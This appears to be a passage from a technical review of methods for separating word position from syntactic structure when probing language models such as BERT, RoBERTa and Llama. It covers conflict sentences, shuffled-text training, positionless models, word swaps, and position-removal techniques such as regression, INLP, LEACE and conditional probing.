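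Some of BERT's attention heads did much better. For each head, Denning and colleagues gave a classifier the ten attention weights between the verb and the nouns in each sentence. The best of the 144 heads reached 79%, and it was nearly as accurate when the two sentences had three syntactic differences (78%) as when they had none (80%). In this head, the verb attended more to the agent than to the patient in most structures. Denning and colleagues conclude that some heads identify thematic roles independently of syntax, but that the roles have little influence on the sentence vectors. They tested only BERT's heads because in left-to-right models a word can't attend to later words.

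The choice of structures determines which shortcuts could produce these scores:

| Rule for finding the agent | Structures it gets right | Pairs of structures it classifies correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the person mentioned first | 6 of 12 | 30 of 66 (45%) |
| Choose the person mentioned first, or second if the sentence contains "by" | 11 of 12 | 55 of 66 (83%) |

Relative order alone would therefore score slightly below chance, so it can't explain the attention result. But a simple rule that combines order with the word "by" would score 83%, more than the best head. The rule fails only on sentences with the structure of "It was the woman who the man gave the milk to". Scoring those sentences separately would help show whether the head does anything more sophisticated.

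Several differences could explain why Denning and colleagues found a weak signal in the vectors and Dawlah and colleagues found a strong one. Denning and colleagues' classifiers had a harder task, because they had to compare two sentences and generalise to structures absent from training. Accuracy rose when training included all 12 structures, but Denning and colleagues suspect that the classifiers partly memorised the sentence templates. They also suggest that the roles may be in the vectors of other words, or in a nonlinear or verb-specific form. In the verb-specific case, a model might represent "the one who rescues" and "the one who pulls" without representing what they have in common. The two studies also used different models, so their results don't directly contradict each other.

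### Free word order in Greek

Researchers can vary word order more freely in languages with case marking than in English. In Greek, the form of the article can show that a noun is the subject, so the noun can come before or after the verb without changing the meaning.

Zacharopoulos and colleagues used this freedom in September 2026 to study three versions of Llama adapted to Greek. Their sentences contain a relative clause in one of two orders:

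| Order | Greek | Word for word |
|---|---|---|
| canonical | Ο δάσκαλος που η μαθήτρια συμπαθεί φεύγει | the teacher that the student likes leaves |
| non-canonical | Ο δάσκαλος που συμπαθεί η μαθήτρια φεύγει | the teacher that likes the student leaves |

Both mean "The teacher that the student likes is leaving". The article "η" marks the student as the subject of "likes" in either position. The main experiment used 128 sentences and a follow-up used 1,024, with the same mix of genders, numbers and verb types.

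For each sentence and layer, the probe had to predict the clause's word order from only four numbers that summarised the vectors after the word "που" ("that"): their mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis. Probes did better than chance from the early layers on, were best in the middle layers and fell towards chance in the last ones. The 1,024 sentences gave the same overall pattern.

When tested on early layers, the probe trained on late layers labelled 98.0% of canonical clauses and 99.3% of non-canonical clauses as canonical. Zacharopoulos and colleagues took the errors on non-canonical clauses as a sign that late layers recode sentences towards the canonical form. But the errors could also arise if the early layers' summary numbers fell on one side of the boundary the probe learned from late layers.

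Two other results are better evidence for a change of format. The late probe ranked the early-layer sentences worse than chance, tending to give non-canonical clauses the higher "canonical" scores. The probe's coefficients also changed sign around layer 22, but with only four coefficients, this is a coarse measure.

The probe in this study is trained to predict word order. The student is the subject in both versions, so the probe never has to identify a grammatical role, and high accuracy shows only that the vectors contain word order. Zacharopoulos and colleagues acknowledge a related problem. The same order is always the canonical one in their sentences, so the probe might detect either that particular order or whatever is most usual in Greek.

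A small change to the sentences would turn them into a test of grammatical role. Replacing "η" with the accusative "τη" in the non-canonical version gives "the teacher that likes the student", which makes the student the object but keeps every word in the same place. A probe could not use position to tell subject from object, but it could use the article, so the researcher would also need to control for the article's form. *Organization and Independence or Interdependence?* describes a brain experiment in which noun position accounted for 20% of the variation in one analysis of EEG recordings and the subject–object distinction for 6%.

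### One word order, two structures

Ambiguous sentences make it possible to vary the structure without changing the word order. One example is "The chef saw the waiter and the cook ___ leaving". With "was", the sentence has two separate clauses, and the chef saw only the waiter. With "were", the chef saw that both the waiter and the cook were leaving. The words before the gap are the same and in the same positions in both cases, so position can't determine the structure.

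*What if This Modified That?* (2021) tests sentences of this kind by adjusting a model's vectors until a probe for syntactic distance produces one of the two trees, then having the model fill the gap. Moving the vectors towards the tree with a plural subject made plural words more likely, with clear effects at layers 6 to 14. Similar edits with a probe for tree depth had no consistent effect. The sentence stayed the same, so word position can't explain the difference between the two edits. An edit may also change other information that goes with a tree, such as whether the subject is plural, so the experiment doesn't fully isolate structure.

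Other sentences are ambiguous only for a moment. In "Even though the band left the party went on", a reader may first take "the party" as the object of "left", then realise it is the subject of "went". *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models* (2022) reports that probes assigned a structure lower probability when the rest of the sentence fitted the other structure. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) found that probes favoured one reading but gave moderate probability to both. A probe that used only linear distance would give the same answer when experimenters replaced a verb such as "left" with "performed", which doesn't take an object here. But the verb is a lexical cue, so a probe whose answer does change may be relying on the verb rather than on structure.

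Natural text also contains phrases with the same word order but different structures. In *Construction Identification and Disambiguation Using BERT*, Scivetti and Schneider (2025) trained a linear probe to distinguish expressions such as "day to day" and "chest to chest" from lookalikes such as "sticking plastic to plastic", where the first "plastic" is the object of the verb and the second is the object of "to". The probe used BERT's vector for "to", and no noun appeared in both the training and the test data.

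The probe was over 90% accurate by layer 5, compared with about 68% for a classifier that received only a fixed vector for the noun. Word order within the phrase can't explain the difference, because it is the same in genuine expressions and lookalikes. The surrounding words might explain it, since the lookalikes often follow a particular kind of verb. Lookalikes made up only about 5% of the test items, so unless the score weights the two classes equally, it mostly reflects accuracy on the genuine expressions.

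Scivetti and Schneider then changed the word order without retraining the probes. "Go room to room" became "Go to room room" or "Go room room to", which keep all the words, and "Go to room" or "Go room to", which drop one noun. Probes on layers 1 to 3 often classified these as genuine. Probes on later layers mostly rejected them, most reliably at layer 9. Early-layer probes rejected the versions with "to" at the end more easily than those with "to" before the nouns, perhaps because a preposition usually comes before a noun.

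The versions with all the words show that the later layers' vectors reflect more than which words are present. But "room room to" also has an unusual word order, and the probe might have reacted to that rather than to the missing structure of "room to room", so the original lookalikes are the better test of structure.

### Descriptions in random order

The designs so far have all tested sentences one at a time. *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, from May 2026, applies the polar probe to relations that a model must piece together from several sentences. As with syntax, distance should show whether two things are related, and direction should show how they are related.

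Diego-Simón and colleagues used sentences to describe small networks of people, objects, variables or metro stations. To separate word order from structure, they randomised the order of the sentences and the order of the names within each one. The same fact could appear as "James is the dad of Joseph" or "Joseph is the son of James". For thematic roles, they used pairs such as "follows" and "is followed by", so the agent could come first or second.

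Related names still tend to be close together in such a text, because each sentence names one related pair. They therefore added a question at the end that lists all the names in a fixed order, such as "Who are James, Joseph, and Amelia?", and gave the probe only the vectors from this list. The distance between two names in the list doesn't depend on whether they are related.

They trained the probe on 30 networks and tested it on 50 others. In layers 12 to 15 of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the rank correlation between predicted and true distances was about 0.80. For the type of relation, it was between 0.50 and 0.70, depending on the subject matter. With randomly initialised weights, both scores were near zero. Untrained models do well on syntax trees in ordinary sentences because nearby words are often linked, but in this test distance in the text no longer helped.

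The list may not remove every trace of the original text. When a trained model processes "James" in the list, it can still use earlier mentions of James and the names beside them. Two related names always appear in the same sentence, so a model that recorded only which names occurred together could get a good distance score. The relation's type and direction are harder to explain this way, because "James is the dad of Joseph" and "James is the son of Joseph" contain the same names in the same order.

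The model's answers fit this distinction. When Llama answered questions about the networks, larger errors in the type of relation went with lower confidence in the correct answer, but errors in distance did not. Diego-Simón and colleagues also changed the vector h of the correct answer's name by adding a multiple of the probe's direction for the relation:

h ← h + αv

Here v is that direction, translated back into the model's own space, and α sets the strength. Moving the vector one way made the correct answer more likely and moving it the other way made it less likely, so the probe's directions affect what the model does. The effects were largest in the middle layers.

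The method's accuracy fell as the networks grew, and for thematic roles the score for the type of relation dropped by more than half when the descriptions included just two more people. New names also lowered the scores substantially, but the scores stayed well above the random baseline. The relations are facts stated across several sentences, so the results don't show that the model represents the syntax of any one sentence without using position.

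### Why nonsense words leave position untouched

Another common control replaces ordinary words with invented ones, as in Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky". "The chef chopped the onion" might become "The glorf plimmed the snarb". A reader can still identify the subject and object, but can no longer rely on knowing that chefs chop onions.

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, trained syntax-tree probes on normal English. They then tested the probes on treebank sentences after replacing the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with invented words of the same grammatical form, which left the dependency trees unchanged.

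All the probes did worse on sentences with invented words. For a probe trained to recover the links of the syntax tree, the average score across BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa fell by 15.4 percentage points, so the probes had relied partly on word meaning. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell don't conclude that the models encode less syntax than people had thought, because the probes weren't trained on invented words and might have done better if they had been.

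They also scored two baselines that ignore the words. One is the neighbour rule. The other uses all training sentences of a given length to build a tree from the most common links between positions, such as a link between the second and third words. Both scored exactly the same on the nonsense sentences as on the originals, because replacing words doesn't change the positions in a sentence.

The models' lead over these baselines shrank. On the rank correlation between predicted and true syntactic distances, BERT's lead over the common-links tree fell from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the neighbour rule's 0.584. With the other probe, BERT still recovered 20.4 percentage points more of the links than a baseline that combined fixed word vectors with BERT's position vectors. Each word's identity and ordinal position alone can't easily explain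 that lead, but the baseline doesn't mix information between words, and such mixing can raise scores even in an untrained network.

Researchers can remove cues from both word meaning and noun order by using invented words in sentences with conflicting orders. The glorf is the agent in both "The glorf plimmed the snarb" and "It was the snarb that the glorf plimmed", but it is the first noun in one sentence and the second in the other.

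## What do shuffled sentences and models without position signals show?

Conflict sentences test models trained on ordinary text, while other experiments change the training text. A model trained only on scrambled sentences has little chance to learn syntax. If a probe still finds dependency trees in its vectors, the probe's score doesn't require learned syntax, and a similar score on a normal model is weak evidence that the model learned syntax.

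Scrambling the model's training text leaves two other possible sources of the trees. Researchers probe the model on normal sentences, so the probe can get their word order from the model's vectors. They also train the probe on thousands of annotated sentences, from which it can learn that an article usually depends on a noun just after it.

### Probing models trained on shuffled text

Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) ran the best-known experiment of this kind in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*. They used RoBERTa, a *masked* language model, which learns to predict hidden words from the words on both sides. They trained one copy on normal text from books and Wikipedia, and another on the same text with each sentence shuffled so that no word kept its place. In milder versions, they kept some runs of two, three or four words together. In the most extreme version,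 they replaced the sentences with words drawn at random according to their frequency.

They then trained a small parser to find each word's head from the models' vectors. They also tested, without a probe, whether the models gave a grammatical word a higher probability than an ungrammatical one, such as "are" rather than "is" in "The keys to the cabinet ___ big". The last column of the table gives results for Conneau and colleagues' task of detecting swapped neighbouring words. Chance is 50% in the last two columns.

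| Training text | Heads found by the parser | Grammatical word preferred | Swapped neighbours detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 80.4% | 88.1% | 81.8% |
| Shuffled, some four-word runs kept | 78.0% | 70.7% | 76.1% |
| Fully shuffled | 69.3% | 70.7% | 58.4% |
| Words drawn at random | 74.2% | 50.1% | 57.4% |

The model trained on randomly drawn words was at chance at choosing the grammatical word, but the parser still found 74.2% of heads from its vectors. That is only about 6 points less than from the normal model. (The fully shuffled model's lower score varied a lot between training runs, so the gap between the last two rows may be noise.)

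With a more powerful parser, the differences almost disappeared. It found 90.9% of heads from the normal model, 91.2% from the one trained on fully shuffled sentences and 90.5% from the one trained on random words. Sinha and colleagues suspect that this parser learned most of the task by itself. If so, its accuracy is hardly evidence about the models.

The fully shuffled model beat the normal one on one syntactic task, predicting the depth of a sentence's tree (40.2% against 36.0%). A likely reason is that longer sentences tend to have deeper trees, and sentence length was also easier to predict from the shuffled model's vectors (88.3% against 78.9%).

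The structural probe gave a very different result on this fully shuffled model. Vigneaux and colleagues got a link score of only 9.3, about chance. The probe has only one matrix to fit, so it can learn much less from its training trees than a parser can. But 9.3 is also far below the 26.8 that Hewitt and Manning got from ELMo's word vectors without context, so a lack of syntax is probably not the only reason the probe failed.

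Sinha and colleagues also tested the models on practical tasks, such as judging whether one sentence implies another. After further training on normal text for each task, the model first trained on fully shuffled sentences scored on average only 3.3 points below the normal one. They concluded that masked language models succeed mostly by learning which words occur together.

They suggested that the tasks and probes may be flawed, in which case researchers need harder tests of linguistic ability. Alternatively, language understanding, including people's, may depend less on word order than researchers had assumed and more on the structure of the world, much of which one can infer from which words occur together. For the probes, the first explanation fits the results better, because the test without a trained probe did separate the normal model from the others.

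### What shuffling left behind

Ravishankar and colleagues replied in 2022 that the shuffled models had retained information about word order. Their pairwise classifier did better than chance on the fully shuffled model but not on a RoBERTa without position vectors. They found several ways a model could learn about position from shuffled text.

One source of order in shuffled text is the tokenizer, which splits uncommon words into pieces called subwords. Sinha and colleagues shuffled the words before tokenizing them. If the tokenizer splits "chopped" into "chop" and "ped", then "ped" still directly follows "chop" wherever the word ends up. A model can predict a hidden "ped" more easily if it can tell which token comes just before it, so training favours learning which positions are neighbours.

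Short sentences also keep some of their original order when shuffled. A three-word sentence such as "Chefs chop onions" has only two orders in which every word moves, "chop onions chefs" and "onions chefs chop", and each preserves one of the two original neighbouring pairs. This matters less in longer sentences, because a random shuffle of n words keeps a given neighbouring pair adjacent and in the same order with probability 1/n, or 5% for twenty words.

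To test stricter shuffling, Ravishankar and colleagues trained small models on 100,000 sentences and measured the correlations between the models' position vectors. These correlations should show no pattern if a model has learned nothing about position. Shuffling subwords instead of words weakened the pattern but did not remove it.

They attributed the remaining pattern to sentence length. Some words are more common in short sentences, as "thank" is in "thank you". Position 25 exists only in long sentences, so knowing that a hidden word is at position 25 helps to predict it even after a perfect shuffle. Two further models supported this explanation:

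- For one model, they shuffled tokens across the whole corpus but kept the sentence lengths, which breaks the link between length and vocabulary. The pattern disappeared.
- For the other, they drew most tokens in short sentences from one half of the vocabulary and most tokens in long sentences from the other half. The pattern came back, although the text contained no syntax.

Sinha and colleagues had themselves noticed another possible leak. They had used the same random seed to shuffle every sentence, so all sentences of the same length could have been rearranged in the same way. Training with varied seeds made little difference on most of the practical tasks, but they did not report repeating the probes.

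These leaks gave the shuffled model some access to word order, which weakens the conclusion that order matters little during training. RoBERTa without position vectors averaged 18.6 points below the normal model on the practical tasks. Ravishankar and colleagues also found tasks on which shuffling itself hurt performance more. One is working out whom the pronouns refer to in sentences like "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him", where accuracy fell from 73.5% to 62.9%.

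The conclusion about probes still holds, but the explanation is different. A model mainly learns from the leaks which positions are close together, and much less about English grammar. A model that has learned only which positions are close can still pass the word order of a normal test sentence to a parser, and the parser can learn the grammar from its own training data. The 74.2% is therefore an example of what a probe can do with words and positions alone, not evidence that word order is unnecessary.

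Ravishankar and colleagues' results by linear distance fit this explanation. They trained a probe simpler than the parser and compared each model with the normal one. The fully shuffled model came closest to the normal model on links between neighbouring words. The model without position vectors fell further behind the normal model as the distance between linked words increased, and the gap grew almost steadily.

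### Models without a position signal

Training a masked model such as RoBERTa without any position signal prevents a probe from getting information about the word order of the test sentence. Left-to-right models trained this way can still recover position by "counting" earlier tokens, according to the survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023).

In *On the Interplay between Positional Encodings, Morphological Complexity, and Word Order Flexibility* (November 2025), Tatariya, Poelman and de Lhoneux applied this control to Basque, English, Hebrew, Hungarian, Italian, Tamil and Turkish. For each language, they trained three RoBERTa models on 100 million lines of web text, one with absolute position vectors, one with relative position encodings and one with neither.

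Tatariya and colleagues then trained linear probes on every layer to detect swapped neighbouring words, leaving out Tamil because it had only 70 examples. For most languages, the models without position signals scored no better than chance (50%). The researchers take this as a sign that these models learn little syntax.

But the result follows from the model's design, regardless of what the model has learned. Attention alone ignores word order, so no probe of these models' vectors could distinguish "The chef chopped the onion" from "The chef the chopped onion".

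The task also can't show that a model with position signals represents syntax. A probe could detect the swap from a syntactic analysis or just from how often particular words follow each other. Both require word order, so removing position signals would lower the score in either case. The control therefore confirms only that the probe depends on word order.

The English model with absolute positions and both Hebrew models also stayed at 50%, despite having position signals. Tatariya and colleagues attribute this to training that failed to converge. Yet after further training on annotated trees, the same English model parsed with a score of 78.8, compared with 13.9 for the one without positions. A score at chance on swapped neighbours is therefore poor evidence that a model can't use word order.

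Poor training may also account for part of the gaps in the following table. None of the seven models without positions reached a loss below 6 on held-out text. If the loss is in the usual natural-log units, a loss of 6 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 400 equally likely tokens. Tatariya and colleagues acknowledge that their training settings may have favoured the models with positions. In the parsing scores, a word counts as correct only if both its head and the type of link are right. The agreement test checks whether the model scores a grammatical sentence higher than an ungrammatical one.

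| Language | Parsing, no positions | Parsing, relative positions | Agreement, no positions | Agreement, relative positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 13.9 | 86.6 | 71% | 90% |
| Basque | 9.6 | 84.2 | 87% | 92% |
| Tamil | 16.1 | 62.4 | 93% | 96% |
| Turkish | 26.0 | 68.7 | 72% | 89% |

A model's success without position signals is easier to interpret than its failure. The Basque and Tamil models did almost as well on agreement without word order as with it, so relative order and linear distance can't explain those scores. The models may have matched word endings, or learned which word forms tend to occur together, without analysing the sentence.

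Parsing collapsed even in Basque, where word order is quite flexible. This is partly because repeated words get identical vectors. A parser that receives two identical vectors for "the" can't determine which one belongs to "chef" and which to "onion", however well the model represents the relation between articles and nouns.

### Rearranging the test sentences

It is cheaper to rearrange only the sentences that a finished model reads. Taktasheva, Mikhailov and Artemova (2021), in *Shaking Syntactic Trees on the Sesame Street*, built nine datasets for this purpose, with three kinds of rearrangement in each of English, Swedish and Russian. Each dataset has 10,000 pairs of an original sentence and its rearranged version:

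| Rearrangement | Original | Rearranged |
|---|---|---|
| within a phrase | He did not go to school yesterday | He did not go school to yesterday |
| of clauses | He manages to tell her that she has been resurrected | That she has been resurrected he manages to tell her |
| random | She wanted to go to London | Wanted London go she to to |

The study tested multilingual versions of BERT and BART (a model trained to restore damaged text). Without training a probe, it built trees directly from the model's attention weights, or from how much hiding one word changed the prediction of another. It then compared how many true links were recovered from the original sentence and from the rearranged one. The original sentence's advantage was small for the first two kinds of rearrangement and much larger for random order. In Russian, which has the freest word order of the three languages, more attention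 heads were insensitive to the changes.

Small differences could mean that the models track structure through changes in order, but the neighbour rule would also produce them. In the example with "school", the rule finds two of the six true links in the original ("not" to "go" and "to" to "school") and three in the rearranged version, where "go" is next to "school". In the example with "resurrected", it finds four of nine links both times, because moving a whole clause changes only one pair of neighbours. Random shuffling breaks up both the structure and most neighbouring pairs.

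Taktasheva and colleagues also replaced the models' position vectors with zeros or random numbers. This only slightly changed the differences between original and rearranged sentences, and they concluded that the models barely use position to build trees. The result with zeros doesn't support that conclusion, because a BERT model with no position signal treats a sentence and its rearranged version alike. The difference between the two scores should then be near zero even if both trees are bad. Testing the conclusion requires comparing the trees' accuracy with and without position vectors.

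Random shuffling has the same limitation in newer work. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (October 2026) measures how similarly different language models represent the same set of sentences. The similarity was 0.47 when both models read the original sentences, 0.44 when one model read paraphrases, and 0.22 when one read the original words in scrambled order. Scrambling made little difference in the first layer, so early layers seem to reflect which words are present more than their order. The drop in later layers means that the similarity there depends on more than which words are present, but scrambling changes order, structure and meaning at once, so the result doesn't show which of them matters.

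### Swaps that move words equally far

To separate structure from order, researchers need rearrangements that move words by the same amount but disrupt the structure to different degrees. *Syntactic Perturbations Reveal Representational Correlates of Hierarchical Phrase Structure* (Alleman, Mamou et al., 2021) makes two such comparisons. It uses trees that group words into nested phrases, rather than dependency trees. In "The chef chopped the onion", for example, "the onion" is a phrase inside the larger phrase "chopped the onion".

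Their cleaner comparison swaps two neighbouring words:

| Words swapped | Result | Phrase boundaries crossed |
|---|---|---|
| the, onion | The chef chopped onion the | 0 |
| chopped, the | The chef the chopped onion | 1 |
| chef, chopped | The chopped chef the onion | 2 |

Each swap moves two words by one position. Suppose a model's vector for each word were just a word vector plus a position vector, e(word) + p(i). Swapping the words at positions i and i + 1 would add p(i + 1) − p(i) to one word's vector, subtract it from the other's, and leave the rest unchanged. The size of the change depends only on position, so if neighbouring position vectors are about equally far apart, all three swaps should have about the same effect. If swaps across phrase boundaries consistently have larger effects, displacement can't explain the difference.

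Alleman and colleagues measured the effect as

‖Z − P⁻¹Z̃‖ / √(Td)

where Z holds the standardised vectors for a sentence of T words, each with d entries, and Z̃ holds those for the version with the swap. P⁻¹ puts the words back in their original order, so that the formula compares each word's vector with the same word's vector in the other version. A value near √2 would mean that the two sets of vectors are no more alike than random ones.

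In BERT, the effect was larger when the swapped words were further apart in the phrase tree, and this difference grew in later layers. RoBERTa and three other models gave similar results. In untrained models, the effect was the same for every kind of swap, so the difference comes from training rather than the network's design.

Words in the same phrase also tend to occur together more often, which could make swaps within phrases less disruptive. Alleman and colleagues controlled for how often the two swapped words occur together, and the difference remained. But their control doesn't cover the new pairs that the swapped words form with the words around them. For example, "The chopped chef the onion" puts "chef" directly before "the", an unlikely sequence that a model could detect from word statistics without representing phrases.

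Their other comparison swaps two longer spans, which are either both phrases or both non-phrases of the same lengths. Swapping phrases changed the vectors less than swapping non-phrases, including the vectors of words outside the swapped spans. But for words to move equally far in both conditions, the gaps between the spans must match as well as their lengths. If spans of a and b words are separated by a gap of g words, the words in the first span move b + g places, those in the second move a + g, and those in the gap move |b − a|.

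Alleman and colleagues also checked whether the swaps affected probes trained on normal sentences. A probe that predicts distances in the phrase tree tended to do worse when the vectors changed more, and this relationship was steeper for swaps between words further apart in the tree. The relationship was weak for a probe that predicts parts of speech. So the changes affect information that a tree probe uses, though that information may include word order.

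They suggest repeating the experiment on the models Sinha and colleagues trained on shuffled sentences. If those models reacted equally to swaps within and across phrases, they would probably lack phrase structure, even though a parser can find most heads from the models' vectors.

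## Can position be removed from a representation before probing?

Researchers can try to remove position from a model's saved vectors before probing them, but this works only partly. Unlike shuffling words or withholding position signals, it doesn't change what the model reads or learns. The standard methods remove only what a linear map can detect, so other traces of position can survive. They can also remove information about syntax, because position and structure are correlated. Two alternatives leave the vectors unchanged and account for position statistically.

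### Regressing out position

The simplest method is linear regression. The researcher predicts each entry of a word's vector h from the word's position p, subtracts the prediction and trains the probe on the *residual*, which is what remains:

r = h − (a + bp)

Here a and b are vectors that the regression fits.

Li, Lai and Pylkkänen (2024), in *Semantic composition in experimental and naturalistic paradigms*, applied this method to GPT-2. They trained a small nonlinear network to distinguish single nouns, such as "glass", from nouns in phrases, such as "green glass". Single nouns always came first and nouns in phrases never did, so before training they regressed the vectors on a yes-or-no position variable. The classifier trained on these residuals scored 80% on the two-word material and 60.8% on nouns from children's stories. A classifier trained on the stories scored 83.3% there and 64.3%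 on the two-word material.

In the two-word material, position and label are the same variable. A regression fitted to that material alone would subtract the average single-noun vector from the single nouns and the average phrase vector from the nouns in phrases. Both groups would then have the same average, so a linear classifier would have nothing to use, whether the original difference came from position or from the adjective. A nonlinear classifier could still use differences in spread, because with six nouns and six colours, GPT-2 produces only six different single-noun vectors but up to 36 phrase vectors. The 80% score is therefore weak evidence that GPT-2 represents phrases independently of position. The transfer to stories is better evidence, since a noun like "bath" in "a bath" usually isn't the first word of the text, but 60.8% is a modest score.

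Regression on p also misses any position code that isn't a straight line. Suppose that one entry of each vector is (p − 3)²:

| Word | Position p | Entry (p − 3)² | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| chef | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| chopped | 3 | 0 | −2 |
| the | 4 | 1 | −1 |
| onion | 5 | 4 | 2 |

The best-fitting line is flat, so the regression subtracts only the average, 2. The residual is uncorrelated with position over the five words, but it is −1 for "chef" and 2 for "onion", so a linear probe could use it to tell subject from object in every sentence with this pattern. Curved codes also occur in real models. *The Double Helix inside the NLP Transformer* (2023) reports that position traces a three-dimensional helix in one layer of an example transformer from Google.

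To remove a curve, the researcher can subtract a separate average for each position. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023) splits vectors in this way:

h = overall average + position average + context average + remainder

Subtracting the position average removes position from the mean of the vectors but not from their spread. Take an untrained left-to-right model in which each vector is the plain average of the random word vectors so far. If those word vectors average zero, so does every position, and there is nothing to subtract. Yet the expected squared distance between the vectors at positions i and j, with i before j, is proportional to

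1/i − 1/j

This is 0.5 between the first and second words and 0.8 between the first and fifth. A structural probe works with squared distances, so it could still use linear distance after the subtraction.

### When removal deletes syntax

The opposite error is easier to overlook. Suppose the agent comes first in 95% of noun pairs, and one entry of each noun's vector records its role as 1 for an agent and −1 for a patient, plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.5. The entry contains information about order only because order correlates with role. A probe that uses this entry identifies a noun's role correctly 98% of the time.

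Now code order as z = 1 for the first noun and z = −1 for the second. Role and order match in 95% of cases, so the regression predicts 0.9z and subtracts it:

| Noun | Entry before removal, without noise | Entry after removal, without noise |
|---|---|---|
| agent, first | 1 | 0.1 |
| patient, second | −1 | −0.1 |
| agent, second | 1 | 1.9 |
| patient, first | −1 | −1.9 |

In ordinary sentences, the difference between agent and patient is now small compared with the noise, and the probe's accuracy on them falls to 58%. Its overall accuracy is 60%. A researcher would probably conclude, wrongly, that the original 98% came mostly from position.

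The subtraction also adds position information to the vector. The average for agents was 1 regardless of position before the subtraction, but afterwards it is 0.1 for agents that come first and 1.9 for agents that come second.

### Projecting out position

Another approach finds the directions in the vector space that predict position and deletes them. *Iterative nullspace projection* (INLP), which Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, use to remove grammatical properties, would work as follows for position:

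1. Train a linear classifier to predict position from the vectors.
2. Delete the direction w that it uses, by replacing h with h − (w·h)w, where w has length 1.
3. Train a new classifier on the changed vectors and repeat, until no classifier does better than always guessing the most common label.

With more than two labels, each round removes several directions. Once fitted, the projection can be applied to the vector alone, whereas regression also requires every word's position.

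INLP can remove even more syntactic information than regression does. If the representation in the example had a second entry that recorded order directly, the first classifier would rely on that entry and INLP would delete it. But the role entry would still predict order about 93% of the time, so another round would delete it too. With both entries gone, a role probe would score 50%.

*LEACE* (2023) introduces a less destructive method, also called LEACE. The paper proves that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average vector, or equivalently when the vectors have zero covariance with the label. LEACE makes the smallest change that achieves this. In the example, LEACE keeps the role entry minus 0.9 times the order entry, the same residual that regression produced, so the role probe again scores 60%. Without the separate order entry,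 it would have to delete the role entry entirely. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) constructs an exact case in which small covariances make LEACE delete the whole vector.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that this conflict is general. If role and order are correlated, a representation that hides order from linear classifiers both overall and among nouns with the same role must also lose all linear information about role. Their experiments used images. In all four models tested on photographs of faces, LEACE left the erased attribute readable within groups.

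Their alternative equalises the averages only within each group. Applied to position, it would remove the average difference between first and second nouns separately among agents and among patients. In the example, it deletes the order entry and keeps the role entry, so the probe stays at 98%. If the vector contained only order, the role probe would fall to chance. A control for position should produce both results. The method still needs conflict sentences, because without agents in second place there is no average to compare. A nonlinear probe might also still recover order.

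### Do syntax and position use separate dimensions?

Projection would do little harm if models stored position and syntax in separate dimensions. The joint probes in *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes* already showed some overlap between syntactic and linear distance in BERT-large. To compare dimensions across structures, Limisiewicz and Mareček split the structural probe's matrix into a rotation V and a list of weights s:

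d(i, j) = ‖s ⊙ V(h_i − h_j)‖²

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. All the structures share one rotation, but each has its own weights. Training pushes most weights to nearly zero, so the remaining ones show which dimensions a structure uses.

Position was one of four kinds of structure in the study, along with dependency trees, random trees and a tree of word meanings in which, for example, "dog" comes under "animal". For each kind, they trained one probe on distances between words and another on each word's depth. For position, "depth" means ordinal position. The table gives the number of shared dimensions at layer 16, with each probe's own total in brackets:

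| Probe | Shared with ordinal position (14) | Shared with linear distance (70) |
|---|---|---|
| Depth in the dependency tree (62) | 10 | 19 |
| Syntactic distance (126) | 9 | 23 |
| Depth in the tree of meanings (20) | 0 | 4 |
| Distance in the tree of meanings (131) | 0 | 7 |
| Depth in a random tree (131) | 13 | 33 |
| Distance in a random tree (262) | 10 | 50 |

The probe for ordinal position used 14 dimensions, and the probe for depth in the dependency tree used 10 of the same ones. Chance would give an overlap of about one dimension, but a random-tree probe shared 13 of the 14, so the overlap isn't specific to syntax. Limisiewicz and Mareček conclude that word meaning is separate from both syntax and position in most layers, but they don't claim that syntax and position are separate from each other.

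Deleting the 70 dimensions used for linear distance would also remove 23 of the 126 used for syntactic distance, or 18%. They did not try this, but they did delete random quarters of the dimensions used by a separately trained probe for syntactic distance. The correlation between that probe's predictions and the true distances fell only from 0.842 to 0.800. Much of the syntactic information might therefore survive removing position, unless the 23 shared dimensions matter more than average.

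Deleting a few dimensions that contain position doesn't guarantee removing it, because other dimensions may contain copies. A probe with a penalty that favoured fewer dimensions recovered ordinal position from just three, with a correlation of 0.981. For word classes, *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations* (2021) contrasts its method, which deletes only the smallest set of dimensions that distinguishes types of verb (three) or noun (four), with INLP, which deletes every direction that predicts the label.

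### Giving the probe position as an input

*Conditional probing*, the method of Hewitt and colleagues, deletes nothing. To apply it to position, the researcher trains one probe on position and the representation together, and another on position and a block of zeros:

gain = performance([p; h]) − performance([p; 0])

Both probes receive position as input, so the gain doesn't include position information that the representation merely repeats. If performance is measured as negative cross-entropy loss, the gain estimates the conditional mutual information I(H; Y | P) for this type of probe.

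In the example with the noisy role entry, order alone gives 95% accuracy, and the best combination of order and the role entry gives 99.2%. Conditional probing therefore detects the role information that regression mostly destroyed. The gain is 4.2 percentage points out of a possible 5.

How large the gain can be depends on the test sentences. If the agent comes first in only 75% of pairs, the same role entry raises accuracy from 75% to 98.1%, a gain of 23.1 points. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes dividing the gain by its maximum:

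share recovered = (score with both − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the best score from the simple input alone, and the ceiling is the best score from the full input. The probe recovers 84% of the gap between them in the first set of sentences and 92% in the second, which reflects much better that the representation is the same in both. Garg demonstrated the problem on transformers trained to combine the results of simulated studies. When the data changed, the gain in R² fell from 0.58 to 0.31, but the maximum gain also halved. The share recovered stayed at 0.95, so the smaller gain doesn't imply a worse representation.

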